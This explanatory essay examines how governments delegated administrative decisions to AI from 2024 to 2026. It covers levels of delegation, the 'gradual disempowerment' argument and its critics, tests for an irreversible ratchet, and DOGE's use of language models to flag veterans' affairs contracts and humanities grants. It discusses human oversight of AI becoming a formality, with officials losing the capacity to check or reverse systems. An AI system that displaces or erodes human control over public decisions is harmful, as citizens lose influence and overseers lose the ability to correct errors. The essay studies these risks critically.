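# Government delegation of administrative decisions to AI systems, 2024 to 2026

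## What does it mean for a government to delegate a decision to an AI system?

Public bodies make millions of decisions a year about particular people, firms and rules, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, which bidder wins a tender, whether a grant continues and what a regulation says. Between 2024 and 2026, several governments began to hand parts of this work to AI. They mostly used large language models, systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write in response to instructions. US officials used them to sort contracts and grants for cancellation and to mark regulations for repeal. Civil servants elsewhere used them to summarise cases and draft advice, and Albania gave an AI character the title of minister. In such cases, it is often unclear whether a government gave up the decision itself or only some of the work behind it. It is also unclear how easily a government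 can reverse such changes, which matters because some researchers argue that people could gradually lose influence over their own states through a series of convenient steps.

Much of the American material concerns the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. President Donald Trump created it in January 2025 through the executive order *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), and later orders directed it to work on cutting federal spending, staff and rules. It consisted of a unit in the president's own office and small teams inside the agencies. The teams advised agency heads, who kept their legal powers under the order. DOGE formally ended on 4 July 2026, but Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, dates its practical end to late 2025. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, which Mion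 (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, describes as far short of its goals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports in *DOGE* (2026) that only the temporary organisation ended. The wider US DOGE Service survived, and one of its officials told the news site FedScoop in April 2026 that it was adding staff.

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that settles a matter such as a benefit claim, a tender, a grant or the text of a rule. A government delegates one when it lets an AI system do some or all of the work that settles it. The definition takes in a summary tool on a clerk's screen as well as a machine that refuses claims unattended, so it helps to mark how far a delegation goes. There are four levels:

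1. The system prepares material, and an official works out the answer.
2. The system recommends an outcome, and an official adopts or rejects it.
3. The system sets an outcome, which takes effect unless an official objects.
4. The system decides alone.

### One claim at four levels

In a hypothetical case, Maria, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, hurts her back and claims a disability benefit. The law grants it to anyone who "cannot reasonably be expected to work". Her sixty-page file contains a form, wage records, a physiotherapist's notes and letters from two doctors, one of whom thinks she could manage a desk job.

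At level one, a language model reads all sixty pages and writes a one-page summary. Jonas, the caseworker, reads the summary and opens the two letters because it shows that they conflict. He concludes that nobody will hire Maria for a desk job, and signs the award. Jonas makes the decision, but he relies on material that the model selected. If the summary had reduced both letters to "doctors report limited capacity", he would have had no reason to open either, and would have decided without knowing that they conflicted.

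At level two, the summary ends with a recommendation to refuse the claim. Jonas can still open the whole file with one click, and he still signs the decision. Agencies call this "human review" or "a human in the loop", meaning that an official must check the output before it takes effect. Whether Jonas makes the decision himself depends on what he does next. He may read the letters and disagree, or he may sign without reading them because he has forty claims to clear before the evening.

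At level three, the refusal letter goes out on Friday under Jonas's name unless he stops it. He sees a list of the week's outcomes and opens a few that look odd. The system decides most of the claims on the list without any person reading the file.

At level four, the system reads the file and picks the outcome without a list. The agency's computer then prints Maria's refusal under the name of a director who doesn't know about her claim. A person looks at the claim only if she appeals.

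A level describes how an agency has arranged the work, but practice can drift from that. If Jonas and his colleagues never reject a recommendation, their level-two office is hard to tell from a level-four office.

### Signing and deciding

Economists distinguished between signing a decision and making it long before language models existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. They observe that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

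In their model a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike at first, some of them very bad. Each can study the options, at a cost in effort. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has learned it picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. One who has not learned it accepts the subordinate's proposal, since a blind choice of her own could land on a disaster, while the subordinate's favourite is worth on average some fraction α of B to her. Leaving aside the cost of study, her expected payoff is

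E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

and the subordinate has effective control with probability (1 − E)·e, although the superior holds every formal right throughout.

Suppose Jonas is the superior, and his system always has a recommendation (e = 1), worth on average 80 per cent of the best outcome (α = 0.8). If he studies one file in ten and follows the system on the rest, he still gets 82 per cent of what full knowledge would bring him. Studying one more file gains him (1 − αe)·B, here a fifth of B. This gain shrinks as the system gets better, so he has less reason to check a good system. Overload and urgency also weaken the case for checking, because they make files harder to study. On this account, signing without reading can be a sensible use of Jonas's time. Psychologists add a less rational cause, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence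 should have led to a different answer.

Level three resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior can reverse the project later. Reversal has a downside for her, so she does it only if she discovers that letting the project stand would be worse. For Jonas, reversal means pulling the letter, writing a note to explain why and falling behind on the rest of the list. He lets errors through if they seem less serious than that trouble. An agency can therefore shift control to a machine by making objections tedious, without changing anyone's legal powers.

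Aghion and Tirole's model applies only partly to AI systems. Their main reason for giving a subordinate more control is that he then works harder at finding good projects, but a language model has no career to advance and will not try harder because Jonas stops checking its work. The part about information still applies, so whoever has studied the file tends to control the outcome unless someone else studies it too.

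A signature does not show who decided. Jonas's name is on the letter at each of the first three levels, and the letters look the same. Telling them apart requires knowing how long he had, whether he opened the file, how often he departs from the recommendation and what happens to him when he does. A low rate of departure may mean that nobody checks or that the system is usually right. The same problem arises higher in government. DOGE's teams could formally only advise, and agency heads kept their authority, but these roles do not establish who had effective control over any given cancellation.

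### From caseworkers to programmers to prompts

Level four is older than language models. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands, computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. These systems follow fixed rules that programmers write in advance, such as paying a set amount if the child is under 18 and the other conditions hold. Officials handle the remaining cases, such as claims that match a fraud rule or involve another country.

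*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the Dutch student grants agency reached that point. At first, its officials had wide discretion to judge each case as they saw fit. They knew many of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on, but they could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

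In the mid-1960s the agency brought in computers to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision, and officials who were still formally responsible merely pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law specified the assessment in such detail that the computer decided by itself, and a person examined an application only if the student objected. The agency had gone from level one to level two and then straight to level four. Each step prepared the way for the next, because a computer that handles one stage of a process needs standardised input from the stage before. Politicians approved the budgets and rule changes, but Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable.

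System designers and the legal staff around them still exercised discretion, because they had to decide what a vague term in the law meant before a computer could apply it. Their decisions set policy for every applicant at once, and they could get it wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the way the student finance software handled travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies put their decision trees online so that citizens could check them. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schaefer and colleagues (2023) found that data staff in the Dutch police also exercise discretion and are aware of the public values at stake, yet use a variety of arguments to play down their own responsibility.

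Laws with an if/then structure are much easier to translate into fixed software rules than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. The test in Maria's case, whether she can "reasonably" be expected to work, requires such weighing.

With a language model, an agency can largely avoid having to define a statutory word like "reasonably" before it automates a decision. The agency writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, which can repeat the wording of the statute. The model then applies its own reading of the word to each file. That reading comes from its training, and neither the legislature nor the agency wrote it down. Some of the discretion passes to whoever writes the prompt, and the rest ends up in the model, where no official exercises it.

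Publishing the prompt would therefore show citizens the question but not most of the rule that determines the answer, which makes the remedy Bovens and Zouridis proposed much less effective. A change of wording, or a new version of the model from the supplier, can alter outcomes across thousands of cases without any change in the law. The same file can also get different answers on different runs. Delegation also takes less time and effort. Automating Dutch student grants took two decades and an act of parliament, whereas one employee can write a prompt in an afternoon, even for a task that few would have tried to draw as a decision tree, such as judging whether a contract is essential.

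Delegating decisions to a model also has benefits. Bovens and Zouridis worried that fixed rules shut out relevant facts. Under the automated Dutch system for speeding fines, a driver who could prove that the traffic sign had been missing no longer got a reduction. A model that reads letters can take such a fact into account. An agency can also run a prompt over thousands of old files and compare the results with what its officials decided. It would then know more about how the system decides than it probably ever knew about how Jonas did.

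### How this differs from delegating to a central bank

Democracies already delegate major decisions to unelected bodies. Central banks set interest rates and regulators write binding rules, often with far more expertise than the politicians who oversee them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such delegation works because the body that delegates can monitor the agency, assess its performance and revoke the arrangement. For example, a central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify before legislators who have their own economists, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end. These checks work independently, so legislators may still question a bank's leaders even if the bank explains its decisions poorly.

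Rost mainly discusses a hypothetical superintelligent authority, under which all these checks would fail together because the overseers could no longer judge the work. A benefits office is far from that point, since Jonas can judge Maria's claim if he has the time, but the checks still take a different form there. An agency can log every prompt and output, which is more than a central bank reveals about its deliberations, but somebody has to read the logs. A model will give reasons on request, but they may not describe what produced the output, so the people who chose to use the system have to answer for a refusal. Rost points out that replacing personnel has no analogue when the agent is not a person. The agency can switch suppliers, but the possibility of being replaced does not make a model more careful. A central bank also gets its mandate from a legislature, whereas an agency can start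 using an AI tool as office software without anyone having settled how much the tool may decide.

Revoking a delegation looks easier when the delegate is a machine, because no statute protects its independence and it has no term of office. An agency could in principle stop using it within a day, but people can take over the work only if the agency still employs some who can do it. The Dutch grants agency kept a few caseworkers in its objections department after 1986 and replaced the others with staff who typed in forms. An agency in that position keeps the legal right to decide every claim itself, but would have to hire and train caseworkers before it could exercise that right.

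## What does the gradual disempowerment argument predict for states, and how could it be tested?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and states step by step, as AI replaces the human work on which these depend. On this view, whole societies could end up like an agency that has kept its legal powers but lost the staff to use them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any official planning it, because each replacement can look reasonable to the people who order it. The paper supports its argument with historical examples but has no data on agencies that use AI. Testing the argument therefore means working out what should happen in a benefits office or a procurement department if it is right.

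### Why states serve their citizens, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments' dependence on their citizens, though less visible than elections and public consultations, may do more to push governments towards what people want. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army, staff government offices and mostly obey the law without being forced to, and governments have had to offer something in return. On this view, states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies about two generations later. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders.

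AI could remove a state's need for its people in taxation, security and law at the same time. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, tax revenue will come mainly from the profits they generate, and the government will have one less reason to keep its people skilled and productive. Automated surveillance and weapons could let it keep order with fewer police and soldiers and stop protests before they grow. If AI models draft and interpret the law, fewer officials and judges will exercise discretion in applying it, and citizens may find it too complex to follow without AI.

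Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to adopt AI. A state that relies on people may fall behind rivals that don't, AI can do administrative work faster and more cheaply, and AI that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

The result might look like good government. Crime and petty corruption could fall and services could speed up, while elections continue on schedule. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight boards would still meet, though they might need more AI to understand what they oversee. Since the state would depend less on its citizens, it would lose less by ignoring them or cutting back their rights. In the paper's extreme version, the state comes to treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk and removes them.

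*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this loss of control to the long struggle in China between emperors and the ministers who governed under them. An emperor's approval counts for less when somebody else has filtered the records and drafted the decision, as with Maria's file.

The argument's claim that a state will serve its citizens less if it needs them less is the step most open to dispute. Democratic governments spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, largely because they vote, and votes might continue to protect everyone in the same way. But these governments still rely on workers, soldiers and officials, many of whom would resist if elections were cancelled. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people in a state that could do without all of them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much this dependence matters, because no society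 has yet lived without it.

### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue and relies less on taxing its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Profits from AI could fund a state in the same way.

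The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, since an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. But it may overstate the danger for most rich democracies, which would already have strong representative institutions when AI revenue arrived. Norway had such institutions before it had oil, which is probably why it remains a responsive democracy after earning a great deal from oil.

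Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, overstate the comparison with rentier states when they write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens, for example, get free schooling and health care. Rentier states are stronger evidence that a government can govern without its citizens' consent than that it will let them go hungry. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, to be passed before governments lose interest in their citizens' needs. The tax would protect public budgets, but it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that distributes AI wealth gains leverage over the people who receive it.

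Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so the fiscal part of the argument can't be tested yet. Government actions between 2024 and 2026 are mainly evidence about the administrative part, which concerns officials whose work and judgment the state might no longer need.

### Ratchets before AI

One can infer from Kulveit and colleagues' claims that delegation by states would work like a ratchet, with each step making the next more likely and a return to human decisions harder. They do not use that word in their discussion of states. They come closest in a passage on the economy, where they say that people who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. A civil service that stops training caseworkers would fit that description.

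The economic historian Robert Higgs had already applied the image to the US federal government in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In an article on the website of the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he notes that several common measures of the size of government show the pattern in the twentieth century, with sudden growth during crises. According to the institute's summary of the book, wars and the Great Depression wore down the traditional barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted each emergency.

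The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that crises explained so much of the growth of government, and thought that most of it would have happened without war. Econlib (2014), an economics website, quotes his counterexample of Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression but still built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Similarly, a steady rise in government use of AI is weak evidence of a ratchet unless one can say how much use would have risen anyway.

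Political scientists offer a more precise mechanism, path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argued that early steps in politics can become harder to undo over time because people learn skills, write rules and form expectations that suit the existing arrangement.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which draws on Pierson's work to study AI in state and county welfare offices, comes closest to an existing test. It describes an "institutional ratchet", in which routine changes run in one direction and reversing them is harder than making them. Even when agencies were forced to change course, the AI system became entrenched again. The study finds the ratchet only where the system's output is a sanction, people check it only at the end or not in any meaningful way, and formal rules keep expanding.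 In established systems, human oversight and arrangements for who pays for errors stayed stable and limited the ratchet. If that holds outside American welfare, an agency's design choices matter more than whether it uses AI.

Economists have a formula for this kind of lock-in. W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can win because each adopter makes it more attractive to the next, even if a rival would have served everyone better. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts his equation to people who hand work to AI:

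U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

In this model, users gain at first because AI produces results at low cost. As more people use it, the quality of the results falls, since errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the output. Each new user also benefits the others, for instance through shared formats and know-how. As long as that benefit is larger than the drop in quality divided by the cost of getting the results, AI keeps looking more attractive while the quality of the work declines.

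### When going back costs too much

A hypothetical agency spends 10 million a year on caseworkers. An AI system would cost 2 million a year, and the agency expects its errors to cost another 3 million in appeals and compensation. The expected total of 5 million is half of what the agency spends now, so it adopts the system and lays off the caseworkers. But the errors cost 11 million a year. The agency now pays 13 million a year, 3 million more than it paid for caseworkers, or 9 million more over its three-year planning period.

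Going back means recruiting and training a new staff. If that costs 4 million, the agency gains 5 million over three years by doing it. If it costs 12 million, the agency would lose 3 million, so it keeps a system that it would never have adopted had it known about the errors. More generally, going back pays if

R < T × (A + E − S)

where R is the cost of rebuilding the staff, T the number of years the agency looks ahead, A the yearly price of the AI system, E the yearly cost of its errors and S the yearly cost of the staff.

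If the same agency looked five years ahead, it would pay 12 million to go back, since the excess would then come to 15 million. A minister who looks only one year ahead would not pay even 4 million. The choice also depends on who bears the cost of the errors. If claimants who were wrongly refused bear 8 of the 11 million, the agency's own bill is the 5 million it expected, so it has no financial reason to go back even if rebuilding is free.

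Delegation can raise R by itself, because caseworkers who leave find other jobs and those who stay get out of practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this for a single learner, whose skill grows with practice and decays when AI does the work. If the learner delegates a fixed share of the work, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If the learner delegates more whenever the AI-assisted work appears to go better, the learner ends up in one of two stable states, one of them with low skill, depending on the starting point. A more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill, because delegation appears successful for longer. Unlike the learner, an agency can hire skilled people from outside, at least while someone else still trains them.

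In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) extends the idea to whole institutions in a future with AI far beyond today's. Each time a government bypasses its experts, it loses some capacity to judge for itself. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding that capacity is no longer worthwhile for any single institution. In Sahoo's simulations, governments fall below this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if citizens can contest decisions and rules reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any agency's history, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts.

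### Five tests for a ratchet

The argument about states, together with these accounts of lock-in, yields five things to look for. Only all five together would show a ratchet.

| Test | What a ratchet would look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI settles more decisions, or agencies move to higher levels of delegation | Use levels off or shrinks |
| Weaker human checks | Officials study fewer files and miss more of the system's errors | Officials, or audits that replace them, catch errors as well as before |
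| Rising cost of return | Agencies lose the staff, skills and procedures they would need to decide without AI | Agencies keep people in practice, or restart human decisions quickly and cheaply |
| Persistence after failure | A system keeps its role after serious errors come to light, though nobody has fixed the cause | The agency withdraws the system, moves it to a lower level or repairs the fault |
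| Self-reinforcement | One delegation brings about the next, for example because the staff who could do the work have gone | Each expansion has its own outside cause, such as a new order or a new budget |

Growth in AI use is the easiest to observe and the least informative, since any useful tool spreads. To measure human checks, *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests tracking the share of decisions that start with a machine and the rate at which people intervene. It predicts that human approval will become a formality in organisations that make AI easy to deploy without setting firm limits. A low intervention rate is ambiguous, as it was with Jonas, but an agency can resolve the ambiguity using cases with a known correct answer, for example by adding a few wrong recommendations to its officials' caseloads and counting how many they catch.

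Useful technology also often makes it more expensive to return to the old way of working. Few accounting departments could go back to paper ledgers, but this isn't a problem because spreadsheets work. The rising cost is worrying when an agency keeps a system that has failed. Even then, the agency may have kept it because rebuilding the old process was too expensive, or because other people bore the consequences of its errors. The cost of returning explains the decision only in the first case. An agency that keeps a system after repairing it may have learned from the failure.

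Self-reinforcement is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that one expansion of automation led to the next. The Dutch student grants agency is close to a clear example, since automating one stage gave it a reason to automate another. Without such a link, successive expansions may be separate choices that a government could stop making.

The short period makes all five signs harder to detect. Staff may take longer than two years to lose their skills, and an agency that adopted a system in 2025 may not have had a serious failure yet. The absence of a sign in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than a contrary case, such as an agency that dropped a faulty system and had people deciding its cases again within weeks.

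A ratchet would still fall well short of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that states stop responding to their citizens. Parliament could still raise a benefit, and every claimant could get the increase, even if no agency knew how to replace the system that pays it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it, disempowerment requires that people lose their practical influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it, so dependence on AI or a temporary delegation is not enough. Evidence for the larger claim would have to come from elsewhere, such as elections, court rulings or protests that no longer change what a government does, although a government could also stop responding to its citizens without AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, along with the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in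 policy, legal work and security.

### Objections to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity figures, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Organisations adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and most relied on methods that were decades old. Hospitals, for example, have reason to be careful, because one tool for detecting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.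 Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. By spring 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it.

A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a slow change can still differ in kind from those brought about by earlier technologies. Slowness also does limited damage to an argument about gradual change, because it delays the outcome and leaves more time to prevent it. The objection has more force against the idea that governments are already handing over decisions that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gives it consequential decisions, and later events can test that prediction. A government in a hurry can skip that stage, however, and Narayanan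 and Kapoor themselves call many of DOGE's uses of AI dubious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without approving each decision. They accept that such approval tends to become a formality, or that systems requiring it lose out to faster and less safe ones. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and designs that make a system's actions reversible. An agency could then read fewer files and still have more control over its system, so the test of human checks has to count audits as well. They also warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, private companies that are even less accountable to the public may end up performing basic public functions.

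Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that states lose an incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value, but he expects a few officials, executives and owners of capital to gain power, rather than everyone losing it. He argues that as long as AI systems do what these people want, they will have truthful advisers to warn them and strong reasons to keep control. This may overrate formal office, since the British government still acts in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. But the monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, so it is a poor example of rulers who failed to notice they were losing control. Most citizens lose influence in either case, so the dispute matters less to them.

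Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably serves human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is plainly right for a benefits office, where claimants gain if a system judges claims like Maria's more accurately than tired caseworkers do. The five tests are compatible with this, because they concern whether an agency can notice a failure and reverse the delegation, an ability it may need even if it never uses it.

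Davidson also argues that societies can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, with better evidence and better AI to help. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a reply from the paper's side, describes leaving the problem to future AI as one of several ways researchers avoid it. That may be true of some researchers, but it doesn't show that waiting is a mistake. The invented agency gives a better reason for doubt, because it learns about the errors only after adopting the system. If rebuilding cost 4 million at the start and costs 12 million once the evidence is available, waiting has ruled out rebuilding. Whether Davidson is right to be relaxed about states therefore depends largely on how fast that cost rises, which researchers can measure.

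*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether states now serve their citizens well enough for public pressure to correct mistakes, as the argument requires. If they don't, citizens have less to lose than the argument implies. Kulveit and colleagues do say that they don't consider present institutions fully aligned with what people want. Still, anyone who claims that AI has made a government less responsive needs to know how responsive it was before. Tests for a ratchet also need a baseline, but a less demanding one, such as how many files caseworkers read and how many errors they caught before they had the AI system.

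### Other reasons why use might grow

Officials may adopt AI simply because it saves them time. Use would then spread fastest where the tools work best, and agencies would drop those that work poorly. Agencies can expand their use of AI a great deal in this way and still control it, as long as they notice errors and act on them.

A government may also want fewer staff, contracts or rules for political reasons and use AI to speed up the cuts. In that case, growth in AI use should follow the campaign and fade when its sponsors leave. But if the campaign removes the people who used to do the work, returning to human staff becomes harder whatever the motive was, and the next government may keep the AI because it has nobody to replace it. Whether the systems stay in use after a campaign ends is therefore more informative than how quickly they spread during it.

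Finally, governments like to look modern, so a minister can announce an AI system that drafts, advises or decides while officials still study the files and reach their own conclusions. The number of announcements would then grow without any change in who has effective control.

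## How was AI used to cancel US contracts and grants?

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review all their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with their DOGE teams, and to end or change them where this would save money or advance his policies. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than nine million veterans, had about 76,000 contracts to review. DOGE staff used language models to speed up the review there and at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a much smaller agency that funds historical research, books and museum exhibits. The VA has released little about who made its decisions, but a lawsuit revealed spreadsheets, emails and testimony that show this much more clearly for the endowment.

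### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who founded the e-commerce company Gumroad, started work on the VA's contracts for DOGE on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had written the first version of a program to sort them, using AI for some of the code. He had no experience of health care or government and no formal training in AI. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts on AI and government purchasing. All of them considered the program flawed.

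The program ran on older, general-purpose models from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use a model for which the VA already had a contract. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages that contain little more than summary information. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could process more than 50 times as much.

The program went through each document twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. It then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel, and gave a reason.

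In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model picked an irrelevant number from the text. The correct values were available in public databases, so there was no need to use AI to find them. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

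For the second pass, Lavingia told the model to flag for cancellation anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". He also told it to flag services that VA employees could perform themselves, "soft services", and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which aim to include groups that have faced discrimination. The prompt did not define DEI, list the contracts that federal law requires or explain what a hospital needs to run. Lavingia also asked the model whether prices were reasonable, but gave it no prices to compare them with.

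Nearly every reason the model generated included some version of the phrase "direct patient care". In about a third of cases, the output stated that the VA could do the work in-house. The model had no information about whether the VA had the staff to do it. In many cases the VA probably didn't, since it had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that some of these services might be better left to contractors.

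He also revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. He said one set of additions probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that all the clarifications responding to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged by mistake. Revisions like these make a program flag more contracts without making it better at recognising the ones a hospital needs.

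### One contract, from prompt to label

One flagged contract paid to maintain ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use these lifts to reposition patients, and the contract described them as critical safety devices that needed proper inspection.

On the first pass, the model failed to extract anything and entered "not found" in every field. It still labelled the contract munchable, on the grounds that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and that the contract was presumably for administrative or similar services.

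The model had treated missing information as a reason to cancel. Lavingia's instructions encouraged this because they exempted a contract only if the model identified a connection with patient care. He could have prevented this mistake by having the program set aside any contract with missing details for an official to read.

The errors on several contracts for internet service at VA offices had a different cause. The model correctly identified what the VA was buying. It described an internet connection as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is true, and concluded that the VA could probably provide the service itself. A newer model reading the whole contract might well have reached the same answer, because the criterion was closeness to patient care, and hospitals depend on many things that are several steps removed from it.

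### From flagged to cancelled

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 by June 2025, according to ProPublica. Those totals include contracts that the program never flagged. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on the DOGE list. One covered maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another covered blood sample analysis for a research project, and others helped recruit nursing staff or measure and improve nursing care.

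Even if the program had flagged all 655 cancelled contracts, the VA would still have kept about two thirds of the flagged contracts at that point, so its officials did not simply carry out the program's recommendations. Two dozen of the cancelled contracts are confirmed to have been flagged, but the true number could be far larger because the VA had not released a complete list of cancellations. An overlap of two dozen might be a coincidence. If the program screened all 76,000 contracts and officials then picked 600 without looking at its results, about 16 contracts would have ended up on both lists by chance.

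Even a complete list would not show which cancellations the program caused. DOGE had started to select VA contracts for cancellation before Lavingia arrived, and officials may have had their own reasons for ending a contract that the model also flagged. Showing that the program caused a cancellation would require knowing what the responsible official saw and whether that official would have ended the contract anyway.

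Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that people reviewed every contract before it was cancelled. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said senior leaders, contracting officials and the specialists responsible for the contracts all took part in the decisions, and that the VA would have a contingency plan before ending any work it couldn't do itself. He also said the cancellations would free billions of dollars for veterans' care.

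If these accounts are right, the program worked at level two, where a system recommends and an official decides. But many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia's program existed, some had very little time to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, in one case just a few hours. An internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether they had more time or space to respond to Lavingia's list. Both descriptions could be accurate, since several people can review a contract without any of them having time to read it.

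At a forum in June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King and Representative Mark Takano complained that the VA had sent them incomplete and inaccurate lists. One witness, Benjamin Ambrose, had worked on a contract to fix glitches between VA computer systems that stopped veterans from receiving benefits. He said that after the VA cancelled the contract, nobody there was left to do the work. If so, restarting it would require finding people who understood those systems, whether or not the program had flagged the contract.

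Senators Blumenthal and King later asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations. According to ProPublica, they wrote that the department had not given Congress a single briefing. Unlike the senators and reporters, an inspector general can examine the files and question the officials who handled each contract, and so could establish what part the program played.

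Lavingia was more open than the department. He published the program online with the approval of Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE, and some contractors contacted him to learn why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. Anyone could then see what he had asked the model, but the worst mistakes came to light only when ProPublica compared the model's answers with the contracts. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave an interview about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using his program.

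### Sorting humanities grants with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities normally takes a long time to award a grant. Outside experts assess the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the agency's chair decides. The endowment rarely cancels a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled the recipients had broken the terms.

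Over three days in early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several recipients sued. In a 143-page ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how the cancellations happened.

Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding DEI and what he called gender ideology, so the endowment's staff began by rating every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under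 the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

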